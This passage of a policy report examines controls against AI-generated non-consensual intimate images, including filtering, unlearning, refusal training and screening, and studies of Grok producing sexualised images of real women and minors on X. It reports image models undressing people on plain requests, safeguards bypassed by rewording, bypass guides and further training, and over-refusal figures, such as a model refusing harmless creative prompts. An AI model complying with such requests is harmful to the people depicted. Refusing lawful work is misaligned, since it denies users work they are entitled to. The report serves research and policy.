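| Advertising | 34 services drew over 24 million visitors in September 2023, helped by social media adverts and referral links | Reporters have documented thousands of adverts on Instagram |
| Payments | Sellers display the logos of major payment companies on their pages | Civitai removed models of real people |

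Hosting providers have the most direct power. When one provider withdrew its service from MrDeepfakes, the whole site became inaccessible. To empty the site with notices, victims would have had to report tens of thousands of posts one by one to operators who had every reason to ignore them. A well-prepared operator can still survive losing a supplier. Website A, for example, uses several domain registrars, changes its network providers and has copies at other addresses.

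For app stores, the size of the problem is better documented than the effect of removals. The apps in both stores together had 705 million downloads and $117 million in revenue. Many of those downloads were probably for other purposes, since the count includes any app that can put a woman in a bikini. Removal makes an app harder for a teenager to find, but an operator can send users to a website instead, and the number of removed apps doesn't show how many users moved there.

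A case on Reddit suggests that promotion is easier to disrupt. Many nudification services give users free credits for recruiting others. Medeiros and colleagues found Reddit posts and comments mentioning these services, and two thirds of them contained a referral link. In October 2025 the most-mentioned service changed its terms so that it could end its rewards programme and cancel users' credits. Mentions of it fell sharply, and most of the rest were complaints about lost credits. Some users switched to other services. The change was the company's own decision, not a crackdown, and the study measured promotion rather than the number of images. The case still suggests that many people advertise these tools for the credits and would stop without them.

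Direct bans on nudification services have a shorter record. Minnesota passed one on 7 May 2026, and most of the leading sites were still accessible on the first day of the EU ban. Both bans are too new to judge fairly.

Acting through suppliers harms lawful users, because a supplier knows even less about a particular picture than a platform does. A payment company can't tell whether the woman in an image consented, so it can only demand that a site drop a whole category. Civitai's users lost lawful portraits as a result. Under EU law they could appeal a host's decision to remove their work, but they had no similar way to challenge the payment company whose demand led to it. Payment companies and hosts could instead have cut off services that advertise nudification and left general image sites alone. That would have protected more lawful work, but the models of real people would have stayed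 on Civitai.

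## Tests of controls built into models

When payment companies pushed Civitai to delete models of real people, the general image generators those models were built on did not change. Developers can change the generators or add checks around them. Some of these controls stop working once a developer publishes a generator's weights, the numbers it learned in training.

| Control | What it changes | Once anyone can download the weights |
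|---|---|---|
| Filtering training data | What the model learns | Stays in the model, but further training can undo it |
| Removing a concept | What a finished model can draw | Stays in the model, but further training can undo it |
| Training to refuse | How the model responds to a request | Stays in the model, but further training can undo it |
| Screening prompts and photos | Which requests reach the model | Users can leave it out |
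| Screening outputs | Which pictures reach the user | Users can leave it out |
| Marking outputs | What the file reveals about its origin | Users can usually leave it out |

A control that an expert can remove may still stop a teenager with a phone. A control can therefore look much less effective in laboratory tests of what is possible than in records of what most people do.

### Filtering the training data

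LAION-5B is the best-known dataset that people searched for abuse images too late. The non-profit LAION published it in March 2022 as a list of links to more than five billion captioned pictures on the web, and Stability AI used it to train the first versions of its image generator, Stable Diffusion. In December 2023, David Thiel of Stanford University reported that it contained child sexual abuse material. LAION released a cleaned version in August 2024. *Video Deepfake Abuse* points out that developers had already trained models on the original by then, and that people still use some of these models, which the cleanup did not change.

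Investigators can find known child abuse images by comparing a dataset with databases of illegal images. Ding and Suresh note that this works much less well for intimate images of adults, because an image doesn't show whether the person in it consented. A developer who wants to keep non-consensual images out of the data may have to remove all nudity.

Stability AI tried this with Stable Diffusion 2, released in November 2022, by filtering adult content out of the training data, but it seems to have gone back to training on such content for SDXL in 2023. *Video Deepfake Abuse* counted the altered versions of each model that users had shared on Civitai. The study gives the number of sexual versions and their ratio to other versions, and the last column is calculated from these two figures.

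| Base model | Adult content in training data | Sexual versions | Ratio of sexual to other versions | Other versions (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1 | Largely unfiltered | 37,075 | 0.49 | 75,700 |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | Filtered | 186 | 0.20 | 930 |
| SDXL | Not disclosed | 19,015 | 0.69 | 27,600 |

Most of the drop to 186 reflects how few people adopted Stable Diffusion 2 for any purpose, though the study treats it as a success for filtering. Harmless versions of the model were almost as scarce, at about 1% of the number for its predecessor. The ratio is better evidence, and it fell by more than half. Some users said they avoided the model because of the filter, while others complained that it was also bad at depicting celebrities and imitating artists. Because users could keep using Stable Diffusion 1, the filter may have prevented few sexual images, even though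 it made Stable Diffusion 2 much less useful for making them.

### Why a model can draw what it never saw

Removing every abusive picture from the training data is not enough to stop a model from producing new ones, because it can combine things it learned separately. Kale and colleagues' models did this when they drew blond people in glasses. An image generator turns random noise into a picture in steps, using the prompt at each step to predict what the finished picture should look like. Its training pictures show glasses on many kinds of faces, so it learns roughly what the word "glasses" adds to any face. If a prompt contains two ideas, both shape the picture, even if no training picture contained both. Illustrators rely on this ability when they ask for an astronaut riding a horse.

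To stop a model from combining two concepts, a developer has to remove at least one of them from the training data. OpenAI researchers once removed all pictures of people from a training set and could not get the resulting model to draw a person. Few customers would want such a model, and child-safety organisations recommend the narrower approach of keeping pictures of children out of any dataset that includes adult sexual content.

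*Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 20 automatic ways of finding children in captioned pictures. The best method found about 94% of them. In a dataset of a billion pictures, 7% of which show children, it would miss more than four million. The same method also removed 27% of one dataset, and the researchers' estimates imply that about three quarters of the removed pictures showed no child.

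The researchers then trained image models from scratch with and without the filter. They used images of a child wearing glasses as a harmless stand-in for abuse material, and asked people to judge the results. The models trained with the filter were less likely to produce such an image on any one try, and the children in their images looked several years older. However, they still produced the target image within a few tries.

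The arithmetic explains why a partial filter gives so little protection. If each try succeeds with probability r, the chance of at least one success in n tries is

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ.

If each try at getting past a model's controls has a 50% chance of success, five tries give at least a 95% chance that one or more will succeed. A filter that halves the chance per try to 25% raises the number of tries needed only to 11, and each try takes seconds. The same filter is more useful on a company's own servers, because the company can close an account after a few suspicious requests, which nobody can do with a downloaded model.

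Further training on pictures of children undid most of the filter's effect. To find out whether a perfect filter would do better, Creţu and colleagues tested a Stable Diffusion model on a Pokémon character that first appeared after the model's training had finished. No prompt they tried produced the character, but after extra training the model generated it reliably. They conclude that filtering out children gives limited protection to closed models and none to open-weight ones.

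The models tested were small, and glasses are only a stand-in. Larger commercial models probably combine ideas better, which would make filtering even less effective. The filter also affected lawful pictures. One of the filtered models had more trouble drawing playgrounds, presumably because most of the training pictures of playgrounds had children in them.

### Removing a concept from a finished model

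Retraining a large model is expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to remove a particular ability from a trained model. These methods, called machine unlearning, adjust the weights so that, for example, a prompt for nudity produces something else while other prompts work as before.

Most controls built into models are brittle, according to the research that *Video Deepfake Abuse* reviews, because the suppressed ability often returns after a little further training and some prompts can still elicit it. Newer methods try to make relearning harder. One from 2025 resisted up to 2,500 steps (small adjustments of the weights) of further training on sexual images, while the model could still learn harmless subjects. A determined user can train for longer. The extra training is a real obstacle for someone working alone, but a much smaller one where one skilled person can share the altered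 model with thousands of others.

### Training a model to refuse

Developers train language models to refuse by showing them examples of harmful requests paired with the desired answers, or by rewarding refusals. A basic image generator cannot refuse and turns every prompt into a picture. But in a chatbot, a language model can check the request first and decline to pass it to the image generator.

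The results depend heavily on the developer. In an audit of text models by the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy (2026), nearly all attempts to obtain harmful answers from Anthropic's model failed, while more than half succeeded with Google's Gemini, and a newer Gemini did no better. A company that builds an app on one of these models inherits its weaknesses but can add checks to make up for them. Meta's chatbot blocks harmful requests before the model can respond, although the auditors call this approach blunt. The audit tested text answers on subjects such as self-harm, so it is only indirect evidence about pictures.

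Open-weight image editors did poorly in a direct test of their controls. AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) tested the models behind the most prominent image-editing apps on Hugging Face by giving each an AI-generated photo of a person and one plain request to undress the person. Seven of the top nine complied. The auditors made no attempt to bypass safeguards, so a teenager could have got the same result.

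### Screening prompts and uploaded photos

A prompt filter can be a list of banned words or a language model used to infer what the user wants. The language model handles context better. Uploaded photos need their own checks, such as detectors for nudity or for faces that look underage.

Nudity detectors are old and widely available, yet most face-swap apps don't seem to use one. Daffalla, Chao and Zeng (2026), in *Dual-Use AI Face Swap Apps Are Mostly Unsafe*, found 420 face-swap apps in Apple's and Google's stores and could test 155. They uploaded AI-generated images of a clothed person and a nude person, and recorded whether the app would put the clothed person's face on the nude body. When an app returned an unclear error, they tried again with two clothed images to see whether nudity had caused the error. They repeated the test for men and women with light and dark skin, because detectors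 can be less accurate for some groups.

About 70% of the apps had no technical safeguard (80% in Apple's store and 59% in Google's). None of the apps described itself as a nudification tool, so the stores could not find them by reading descriptions alone and would have to test what the apps do.

The test excluded fifty other apps because they let users put a face only into pictures supplied by the developer, such as film scenes. This limit prevents the abuse, as long as the supplied pictures are harmless, and it needs no detector that could make mistakes. It also rules out lawful swaps between friends' holiday photos, but that seems a small loss for an app that people use mostly for jokes.

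Screening for copyright is harder because a pirate, a fan and a teacher may all enter the same prompt. *Evaluating Intellectual Property Guardrails of Generative Image Models* (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT Image 1 refused 0% to 40% of requests and Amazon's Titan Image G2 refused 4% to 66%, depending on the type of protected material and the wording. This variation makes it hard for a film studio or an illustrator to know what a model will allow.

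### Screening and marking finished pictures

An output check examines a picture after the model has made it and withholds it if it seems harmful. It can catch a harmful picture that came from an innocent-looking prompt. Because it examines only the picture, it can detect nudity but not a missing consent form or licence. *OVERT* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that FLUX1.1 Pro, which relies on a check of this kind, refused nearly all harmful sexual prompts but few of those that invaded someone's privacy or infringed copyright.

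Few small operators use output checks. AI Forensics found evidence of one in just 3% of the Hugging Face apps it audited. A week after its report, it published a prototype that automatically tests whether a hosted app can make intimate images. Mai and colleagues warned that running a suspect model on a victim's own photo could create new abuse. The auditors partly avoid this problem by using pictures of people who don't exist. Their test can show that a general tool undresses people, but not that someone built a model to imitate a particular woman.

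Marks on finished images do little to prevent sexual abuse, even when viewers can see them. According to Ding and Suresh, many nudification tools already add a watermark or a word such as "FAKE" to their images. They cite a study of public attitudes in which people considered pornographic deepfakes no less wrong when they were labelled as fictional.

### What developers of video models chose

*Video Deepfake Abuse*, the most direct study of whether developers' choices affect misuse, compares two early image generators. OpenAI released DALL-E 2 in April 2022 on its own servers, with filtered training data, screening of prompts and outputs, and suspensions for suspicious accounts. Stability AI released Stable Diffusion four months later as an open-weight model, with a licence it could not enforce and an output filter users could switch off. Stable Diffusion became a main tool for synthetic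 NCII. Although DALL-E 2's safeguards were imperfect, the study found no evidence that anyone had used it for this at scale.

The researchers then looked for the same pattern in ten popular families of open-weight video models. They counted how often each family appeared in sexual and non-sexual forums on Reddit, and among models and videos on Civitai. Wan, from Alibaba, accounted for 16% of the mentions in the non-sexual forums and 40% in the sexual ones. It was also the most common source of the videos that Cui and colleagues traced on 4chan.

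Alibaba had reported, in a single sentence without details, that it filtered its training data for sexual content. Either the filter was weak or users quickly trained the model on the kind of content the filter had removed, and outsiders can't tell which. None of the ten developers' reports mentioned removing concepts, releasing the model in stages or testing it after harmful further training. The researchers wrote to all ten developers and received one brief reply.

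The study describes three other models as disproportionately used for sexual material, but only Wan accounted for a larger share of sexual than of ordinary material on all three measures. Ten models are also too few to separate the effect of safeguards from that of quality, since a better video model attracts every kind of user. Sexual content in general is also an imperfect proxy for nonconsensual content. The comparison with DALL-E 2 is more persuasive, mainly because DALL-E 2 combined several controls with a release that let the company keep them in place.

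Critics argue that such controls are pointless once one capable model is freely available. The study cites contrary evidence from digital piracy, where removing links to pirated material from search results increased legal sales by 11% to 14%, even though determined users could still find copies. Many people who make fake nudes are minors with little technical skill, so added inconvenience may deter them too. But someone who wants a fake nude of a classmate may search for longer than someone who wants a pirated film, because only the film can be obtained legally.

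### Requests to sexualise real people

Journalists have done most of the direct comparisons of the large companies' generators. Early in 2026, nine Reuters reporters gave Grok prompts to sexualise photos, often stating that the person had not agreed or would feel humiliated. According to Malwarebytes, Grok fulfilled most of them, while systems from OpenAI, Google and Meta refused the same prompts. In June, *WIRED* tried prompts that Grok users had used to make degrading videos of famous women. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* reports that ChatGPT, Meta AI and Claude blocked them, while Gemini's results were mixed.

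These tests are small, and reporters chose the prompts. They still show that a company can offer a capable image generator that refuses plain requests of this kind. This matters under the EU ban, which requires safeguards to match the state of the art. The tests also suggest how quickly a company can improve a model on its own servers. *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (AI Forensics, 2026) found that the share of Grok's pictures on X that showed people in minimal clothing fell from about half to below 10% in roughly two weeks.

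A refusal rate depends on what the developer counts as harm. *Unveiled by a Prompt* (SmarterArticles, 2026) describes an October 2026 test in which the *Guardian* gave four assistants an AI-generated picture of a woman in a hijab and asked them to remove the hijab. ChatGPT and Grok did so but would not remove a dress. Gemini refused at first and complied after the request was reworded. Claude, which doesn't edit pictures, said it would refuse even if it did. ChatGPT explained that removing a dress would expose the body, and only later in the exchange acknowledged that exposing a woman's hair can violate her privacy.

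These filters work as their developers intended, but they protect only against nudity, not every exposure a woman might reasonably object to. The EU ban has a similar limit. A notice-based rule could be more flexible, because the woman can explain why a picture harms her. The Take It Down Act lacks this flexibility, since it too covers only intimate images.

### Lawful requests that models refuse

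To measure over-refusal, researchers need requests that sound dangerous but are harmless. Cheng and colleagues generated 4,600 of them for *OVERT* with a language model, along with 1,785 harmful ones. They tested five set-ups, including the version of OpenAI's DALL-E 3 that other companies can build into their products (the API) and the version in ChatGPT.

| System | All harmless prompts refused | Harmless prompts on sexual topics refused |
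|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 with an output filter | 2.0% | 7.5% |
| DALL-E 3 through the API | 18.5% | 34.0% |
| Imagen 3 (Google) | 29.1% | 68.0% |
| FLUX1.1 Pro on its strictest setting | 35.9% | 62.0% |
| DALL-E 3 in ChatGPT | 51.7% | 36.5% |

These rates are far higher than an ordinary user would see, because the team chose prompts that another model tended to refuse. They are more useful for comparing systems. Systems that responded more safely to harmful prompts usually also refused more harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.898, where 1 would mean the two rankings were identical.

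Cheng and colleagues call this a fundamental trade-off, but their results suggest that better filters can reduce it. DALL-E 3 through the API refused fewer harmless prompts than Imagen 3 or FLUX1.1 Pro and also responded more safely to harmful ones, which the researchers credit to its use of a language model to judge prompts. The version in ChatGPT was safer still, but it refused nearly three times as many harmless prompts. Some mistaken refusals did not improve safety. Both FLUX1.1 Pro and DALL-E 3 in ChatGPT refused more of the harmless prompts about crime than of the harmful ones.

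Those models all came out before mid-2025, but newer ones still differ widely. In *IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026), a test of stereotypes in image models, Google's Nano Banana 2 returned no picture for 21.2% of requests, including 44% of those about race. It refused a neutral request for Persian people and their "social and cultural outlook". OpenAI's GPT Image 2 returned no picture for 0.3% of the requests, so a refusal rate as high as Nano Banana 2's was not technically necessary.

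Refusals can also depend on details unrelated to harm. *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested models that read both text and images, and found that adding a blank image to a harmless request raised the refusal rate by up to 34.1 percentage points. A user whose request is refused for such a reason is unlikely to work out what to change.

Controls built into models block some ordinary work by artists and game designers. *The GenAI4IDN Benchmark 3.0* (2026), which tests AI tools for designing interactive stories, reports that GPT Image 2 refused to draw a map for a game about escaping from a mental hospital. Anthropic's text model Claude Fable 5 refused four harmless creative prompts as "violative cyber content", and refused them again when the testers repeated them.

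Researchers have measured the losses to health education, news and satire less directly. A pornography filter can also block a nurse who needs a diagram for a breast examination, and a violence filter may block an illustrator working on a report about a massacre. FLUX1.1 Pro refused 86.5% of the harmless prompts on violent themes. Satire suffers most from rules about names. OpenAI blocked celebrity names in DALL-E 2, and a similar rule for politicians would stop both sexual pictures of them and cartoons that mock them.

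Rewording a refused request helps only sometimes. When Cheng and colleagues had a language model rewrite refused prompts in milder terms, refusals usually fell, but only 66% of the rewritten prompts on sexual topics and 44% of those on crime kept their original meaning. A tool loses most of its usefulness to a cartoonist who has to remove the point of a cartoon to get it past a filter.

### Why an accurate filter can block mostly lawful requests

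We can't learn from developers' own tests how many ordinary users their models refuse. For its safety report on image generation in GPT-4o, OpenAI (2025) turned thousands of conversations with expert testers into an automated test that counted both unsafe pictures and unnecessary refusals. Those are the right two things to measure, but OpenAI's 2026 reports on its newer image models use prompts designed to produce forbidden pictures. The company warns that the results don't represent how often such prompts arise in normal use.

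That frequency matters because mistaken refusals can outnumber correct ones when harmful requests are rare, as in the earlier example of a million lawful requests. The frequency also differs greatly between services. An example is a filter that stops 95% of harmful requests, wrongly refuses 2% of lawful ones, and receives 100,000 requests on each of three services.

| Share of requests that are harmful | Harmful requests stopped | Lawful requests refused | Share of refusals that are mistaken |
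|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 57,000 | 800 | 1.4% |
| 3% | 2,850 | 1,940 | 41% |
| 0.1% | 95 | 1,998 | 95% |

The first two rates come from real services. When AI Forensics monitored image-editing requests on Hugging Face, 73% were sexual, and 83% of those, or about 60% of all requests, were attempts to undress or otherwise sexualise someone. Some of the people in the photos may have consented. On X, Fontana and colleagues found that about 3% of Grok's image conversations led to a non-consensual sexualised picture. The last rate is an assumption for a design tool that mostly professionals use.

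On the design tool, 19 out of 20 refusals are mistakes, although the filter is right about 98% of the lawful requests. If p is the share of requests that are harmful, s the share of those that the filter stops, and f the share of lawful requests that it refuses, the mistaken share of refusals is

f(1 − p) / [f(1 − p) + sp].

To bring that share down to half on the design tool, f would have to be below 0.1%, or one lawful request in a thousand.

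A second check is usually easier to build than a filter that accurate. The design tool's filter flags 2,093 requests. Suppose a slower, more careful model reviews only those, clearing 90% of the lawful ones and wrongly clearing 5% of the harmful ones. About 200 lawful requests and 90 harmful ones would remain blocked. The review would reverse nine tenths of the wrongful blocks and let through only five more harmful requests, provided the two checks don't tend to make the same errors. Developers can also set filters differently for different products. An app that swaps faces has good reason to be stricter than a program for drawing floor plans, and a law requiring the same filter for both would either protect too little or block too much.

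Notice-and-takedown has an advantage here because reviewers judge only pictures that have drawn a complaint. If half of the reported pictures are abusive, a reviewer with the same accuracy as this filter removes about 95 abusive pictures for every two lawful ones. The advantage shrinks when complaints come from error-prone software or from people who want to silence a critic.

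## Grok on X, December 2025 to December 2026

The same business develops Grok and runs X, which leaves little room for the developer and the host to blame each other for a picture, as separate companies could. Grok's developer, xAI, already owned X when the trouble began, and Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX has owned both since February 2026. Grok also has its own account on X. A user can reply to a stranger's photo, ask the account to change it, and get the new picture as a public reply. The same business took the request, made the picture, published it and received any complaint about it.

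### The launch and the restrictions

In late December 2025 Musk announced that X users could have Grok edit any picture on the site with one click, and use of the feature rose sharply on 29 December. Two days later he shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a *New York Times* article (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), reports that Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before that and more than 4.4 million in the next nine. Many users were asking it to undress women or put them in bikinis. On 6 January X's head of product said the site had just had the highest engagement in its history, without mentioning the pictures.

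X first treated the problem as misconduct by its users. In early January its safety account warned that people who prompted Grok for illegal content would face the same consequences as people who upload it, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). X then restricted the tool in two steps. On 9 January (8 January according to the *Times*), it limited image generation through Grok's account to paying users. On 14 January it added technical restrictions meant to stop all users from editing images of real people to put them in revealing clothing. Neither step applied to Grok's separate app and website.

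### Counting the pictures

The best-known estimate, three million sexualised images, comes from *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026) by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British campaign group. The Center drew a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images Grok made between 29 December and 8 January. An AI tool classified 12,995 of the sampled images, or 65%, as sexualised, which scales up to about three million overall, or 190 a minute. To count sexualised images of children, the Center used software to find candidates and then checked by hand whether the person was clearly under 18. It found 101, about 0.5% of the sample, which scales up to about 23,000.

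With a random sample of this size, the larger figure has a margin of error of only about 30,000 images either way. The figure for children is less precise because it is based on 101 cases, and anything from about 19,000 to 28,000 would be plausible.

The definition matters much more than the sampling. The Center counted an image as sexualised if it realistically showed a person in a sexual pose or situation, in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing, or with sexual fluids. It had neither the prompts nor the original photos. The three million images can therefore include pictures of people who don't exist, beach pictures that users wanted of themselves, and pictures made from photos that were already revealing. The Center was open about this, but later accounts often left it out. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) calls the 23,000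 images child sexual abuse material. That goes further than the Center did, since a picture of a child in swimwear could meet its definition without being illegal everywhere.

The *Times* used a narrower test. Its reporters ran two AI models on 525,000 images that Grok posted from 1 to 7 January. One model identified images of women, the other classified images as sexual or not, and the reporters checked a selection by hand. They conservatively estimated that 1.8 million of the 4.4 million images, or 41%, were sexualised images of women.

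*Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), a report for the research group AI Forensics, gives a third estimate. Of 20,000 Grok images from 25 December to 1 January, 53% showed someone in minimal clothing, and 81% of those showed people who appeared to be women. That is about 43% of the sample, close to the *Times* figure. The match is useful because some readers may doubt the neutrality of the Center, which Musk sued in 2023 over earlier research on X. A court dismissed the suit, but an appeal was pending in January.

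Bouchaud also offers some early evidence on consent. Of the people who called on Grok in a reply, 97.5% had not written the post they were replying to. That figure covers every kind of request, including fact-checks, so it isn't a rate of abuse. In some cases, teenagers posted photos of themselves with a harmless request, such as to appear as a ballerina, and other users then asked Grok to sexualise the same photos, which it did.

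Bouchaud's count of images of children was lower than the Center's. A manual check found 30 images of girls or young women in minimal clothing (0.15% of the sample). The two samples cover different days and were assessed with different tests, so the results don't contradict each other, but the gap is a reason to treat the figure of 23,000 with some caution.

### What was still online in mid-January

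On 15 January, 29% of the 101 sexualised images of children in the Center's sample were still available on X, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. Even when a post was gone, anyone with the image's direct URL could still open it.

The images were between 7 and 17 days old by then. If posts came down at a steady rate, 29% remaining after about 11 days would mean an average delay of roughly nine days. Removal at that pace prevents only about 14% of the views of pictures whose audience halves every day. Removals were probably less steady than this, since X may have taken down many posts at once in mid-January. The figures also don't show which posts people had reported, but X hardly needed reports to find these pictures, because its own chatbot's account had published them.

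Notices alone could not have kept up with this volume. At 190 sexualised images a minute, spending two minutes on each would have required 380 reviewers on duty at all times. X also faced no American deadline, because the removal duty in the Take It Down Act did not begin until May. The 2024 audit by Li and colleagues showed that X had a poor record of handling such notices.

### Two million conversations after the restrictions

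Fontana and colleagues did the most careful study of Grok's later behavior. In late 2025 they had asked X for data under the Digital Services Act, which lets researchers request data to study a platform's risks, but X refused. So they set up ten accounts and used them to view Grok's public replies at random times each day and save the most recent conversations, about 60,000 a day. They concede that this probably broke X's rules.

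Between 19 February and 27 March 2026, researchers collected 2,039,067 conversations, including 51,477 in which Grok had generated an image. The images in 1,436 of those were no longer available, perhaps because users or X had deleted them. In the remaining 50,041, the researchers confirmed 1,526 cases in which a user explicitly asked for a sexualised image of a real person and Grok supplied it. That is 3.05%, or 2.94% without the 57 cases in which users wrote as if the image showed themselves. If all 1,436 conversations with missing images had also been abusive, the share would have been 5.8%.

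The cases were spread over more than one week. The share was in the low single digits on most days, with one peak slightly above 6%.

A few users accounted for much of the abuse. The 1,526 cases came from 839 people, and 170 repeat requesters accounted for 56% of them. The nine most active requested a fifth, or about 34 pictures each in the sample alone. X had limited image generation to subscribers by then, so it should have had payment details for nearly all of these users. Closing those nine accounts early would have been a simple upstream control that didn't block anyone else's requests.

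The requests are harder to filter than the word "nudification" suggests. Sixty per cent asked for clothing to show more skin, 54% for a sexualised outfit such as a bunny suit, and 42% for clothes to be removed or opened. Most combined two or more kinds of change. In 28% of cases, the user specified a particular costume, typically by attaching a picture of it for Grok to transfer. A filter that checks only the text may miss such a request, and a nudity detector may not flag the resulting image.

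About 86% of the conversations targeted one person, and 81% of the people targeted appeared to be women. The software labeled 25% of the targets as content creators, 24% as celebrities, 23% as private individuals, 6% as adult performers and 5% as politicians. Donald Trump and Musk were among the most frequent targets. When the researchers checked these role labels, only 52% were right, mostly because private individuals and small-time content creators look much alike on X. The researchers think the true share of private individuals is higher than 23%, but the labels are too unreliable to show much more than that ordinary people were among the targets.

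### Why 65% and 3% are not a before and an after

The two best-known figures measure different things, so comparing them does not show that X's restrictions cut the abuse by 95%.

| Study | Period | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 25 December to 1 January | A person in minimal clothing | 53% of images |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 29 December to 8 January | A realistic person in revealing clothing or a sexual pose or situation | 65% of images |
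| Conger and colleagues | 1 to 7 January | A sexualised woman | At least 41% of images |
| Fontana and colleagues | 19 February to 27 March | An explicit request to sexualise a real person, which Grok fulfilled | 3% of conversations with images |

If a woman asks Grok to draw an imaginary swimmer, the picture counts towards the 65% but not the 3%, which comes from a stricter test. Nobody applied that test to the January pictures. If 50% of them would have met it, the share fell to 3%, which would be a great success. If 6% would have met it, the share halved, and if 3% would have, it didn't change. Fontana and colleagues have no data from before the restrictions, and they say they can't tell whether the problem grew or shrank.

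There is better evidence that the restrictions worked on X itself. In AI Forensics' later monitoring, the share of Grok's pictures that showed people in minimal clothing fell from about half to below 10%. The total number of images also dropped sharply once free users lost access. But X made its two changes five days apart, so the figures can't separate the effect of the paywall from that of the filter. The paywall also blocked all lawful edits by non-subscribers. By the Center's count, a third of the January pictures, or about 1.6 million, weren't sexualised. No study has measured how many lawful pictures X's restrictions prevented.

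### Tests after the restrictions

Conger and colleagues found in January that Grok on X now mostly ignored requests to put women in bikinis but would still put them in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. Grok's app and website continued to generate sexual content in private, so users who wanted it could easily switch from one part of Musk's business to another.

In June, *Wired* found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician still available on Grok's website. Clubic's French report on the investigation, *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026), adds that guides to getting around the safeguards were circulating openly. These failures are separate, because the company could have deleted the existing images at any time, regardless of what its model could still generate, whereas the guides were a problem for the model's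 filters.

In September, the Canadian Centre for Child Protection reported that Grok had enabled users to make child sexual abuse material, according to *X continues to host CSAM content* (Hutchinson, 2026). The *New York Times* also ran an experiment that month and found that users were still sharing such material on X, including items that authorities had already flagged, which hash matching is designed to catch. Neither finding includes a rate, so they show that the problem persisted but not how common it was.

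### The regulators

Ofcom contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation a week later. Ofcom's *Investigation into X, and scope of the Online Safety Act* (2026) explains why it could not also investigate the standalone Grok service. The Act mainly covers services where users share content with each other, search engines and pornography sites. A picture that a chatbot makes for one person, without searching the web, is generally outside the Act unless it is pornographic or other users can see it. If it is pornographic, the service has to check users' ages, but this does not protect the woman in the picture. The same model could therefore make the same fake nude of her on X or in the standalone service, but whether Ofcom could investigate the image's creation depended on which one the user had used.

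Ofcom's investigation into X has moved slowly. On 14 October, nine months after opening the case, the regulator was still gathering evidence and had not issued even a provisional finding, according to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026). Ofcom had discovered that some accounts without verified ages could reach pornography on X. After X fixed this, Ofcom set aside the part of the case about protecting children from pornography, without making a finding. It is concentrating on whether X did enough about illegal content, including intimate images and child abuse material, and promised another update before the end of the year. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

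Britain's data-protection regulator opened its own investigation on 3 February. It may be broader than Ofcom's, because the regulator is investigating xAI as well as X and examining whether the companies built suitable safeguards into Grok when they developed it.

The European Commission opened a case against X under the Digital Services Act on 26 January and had not reached a decision by 3 December, when Vergnolle reviewed it. The Act requires very large platforms to assess the risks their services create and take steps to reduce them. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok as a risk, although Grok had been part of X since late 2024. In one report, X acknowledged that child abuse material was a difficult area but still rated its spread a "low risk item". After examining the legal and technical links between X and Grok, Vergnolle concluded that Grok was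 either part of X or closely enough related that X should have included it in the reports. X may argue that Grok is a separate service.

Other governments acted faster and more bluntly. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, and France opened an investigation, according to Lawfare. Musk called the pressure censorship, and the US State Department warned Britain that "nothing is off the table when it comes to free speech". A national block takes effect within days and needs no proof about any particular picture, but it prevents every lawful use of the tool. Ofcom cited the effect on free expression as a reason it would seldom ask a court to block a site. The blocks did have a commercial effect. SpaceX told investors that inquiries into Grok's images could cause it to lose access to some markets and that this had already happened, as Satter, Wang and Dastin reported for Reuters.

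Apple and Google could have removed X and Grok from their app stores without any government involvement. Both companies had already removed nudification apps, though a small developer's app is easier to remove than one owned by the world's richest man. 28 women's groups and other organisations asked them to remove X and Grok too, but in late January Engadget found both apps still available in both stores.

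### The American lawsuits

Several groups of people have sued over pictures that Grok allegedly made from photos of them as children. Three Tennessee teenagers brought one case, and the images of one of them were made from yearbook and homecoming photos. *Child sexual abuse survivor alleges Elon Musk’s AI chatbot used photos* (Robins-Early, 2026) reports on a woman who says Grok generated new illegal images from photos of her. Musk has denied knowing that Grok ever produced "any naked underage images". *Elon Musk’s Grok AI faces legal challenges over nudification* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that more plaintiffs were making similar claims by November.

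Oregon and Virginia sued SpaceX in the same month. According to *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), the states allege that the company misled consumers about the safety of its products, deliberately gave Grok weaker safeguards to attract users, and failed to stop the pictures from spreading. The consumer-protection claim is shrewd because it concerns the company's statements about its own product, and Section 230 protects platforms only from liability for other people's content. As far as published reports show, none of these suits had produced a ruling by early December on whether Section 230 covers Grok's pictures.

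Grok should be close to the ideal case for Shavell's account of when liability works, because the pictures appeared under the developer's own name and the owner is one of the richest companies in the world. SpaceX set aside more than $500 million for possible litigation losses, according to the OECD's *SpaceX Faces Legal and Reputational Fallout Over Grok AI's Explicit Content* (2026). If all of it were for Grok, that would be about $170 for each of the Center's three million images. The prospect of losses that large ought to make a company careful, but it evidently didn't in December 2025, perhaps because no court had yet made a developer pay for anything similar.

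xAI has also gone to court itself. In July it sued a user accused of making child abuse material with Grok, while it was defending suits over the same kind of material, as Masnick and Bode noted on the blog Techdirt. Police have made arrests, some of them after reports from X to the American clearing house for such material. But the clearing house says xAI's own reports nearly always lack key information, which makes more than 90% of them useless, according to Harrison Dupré.

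### X's account

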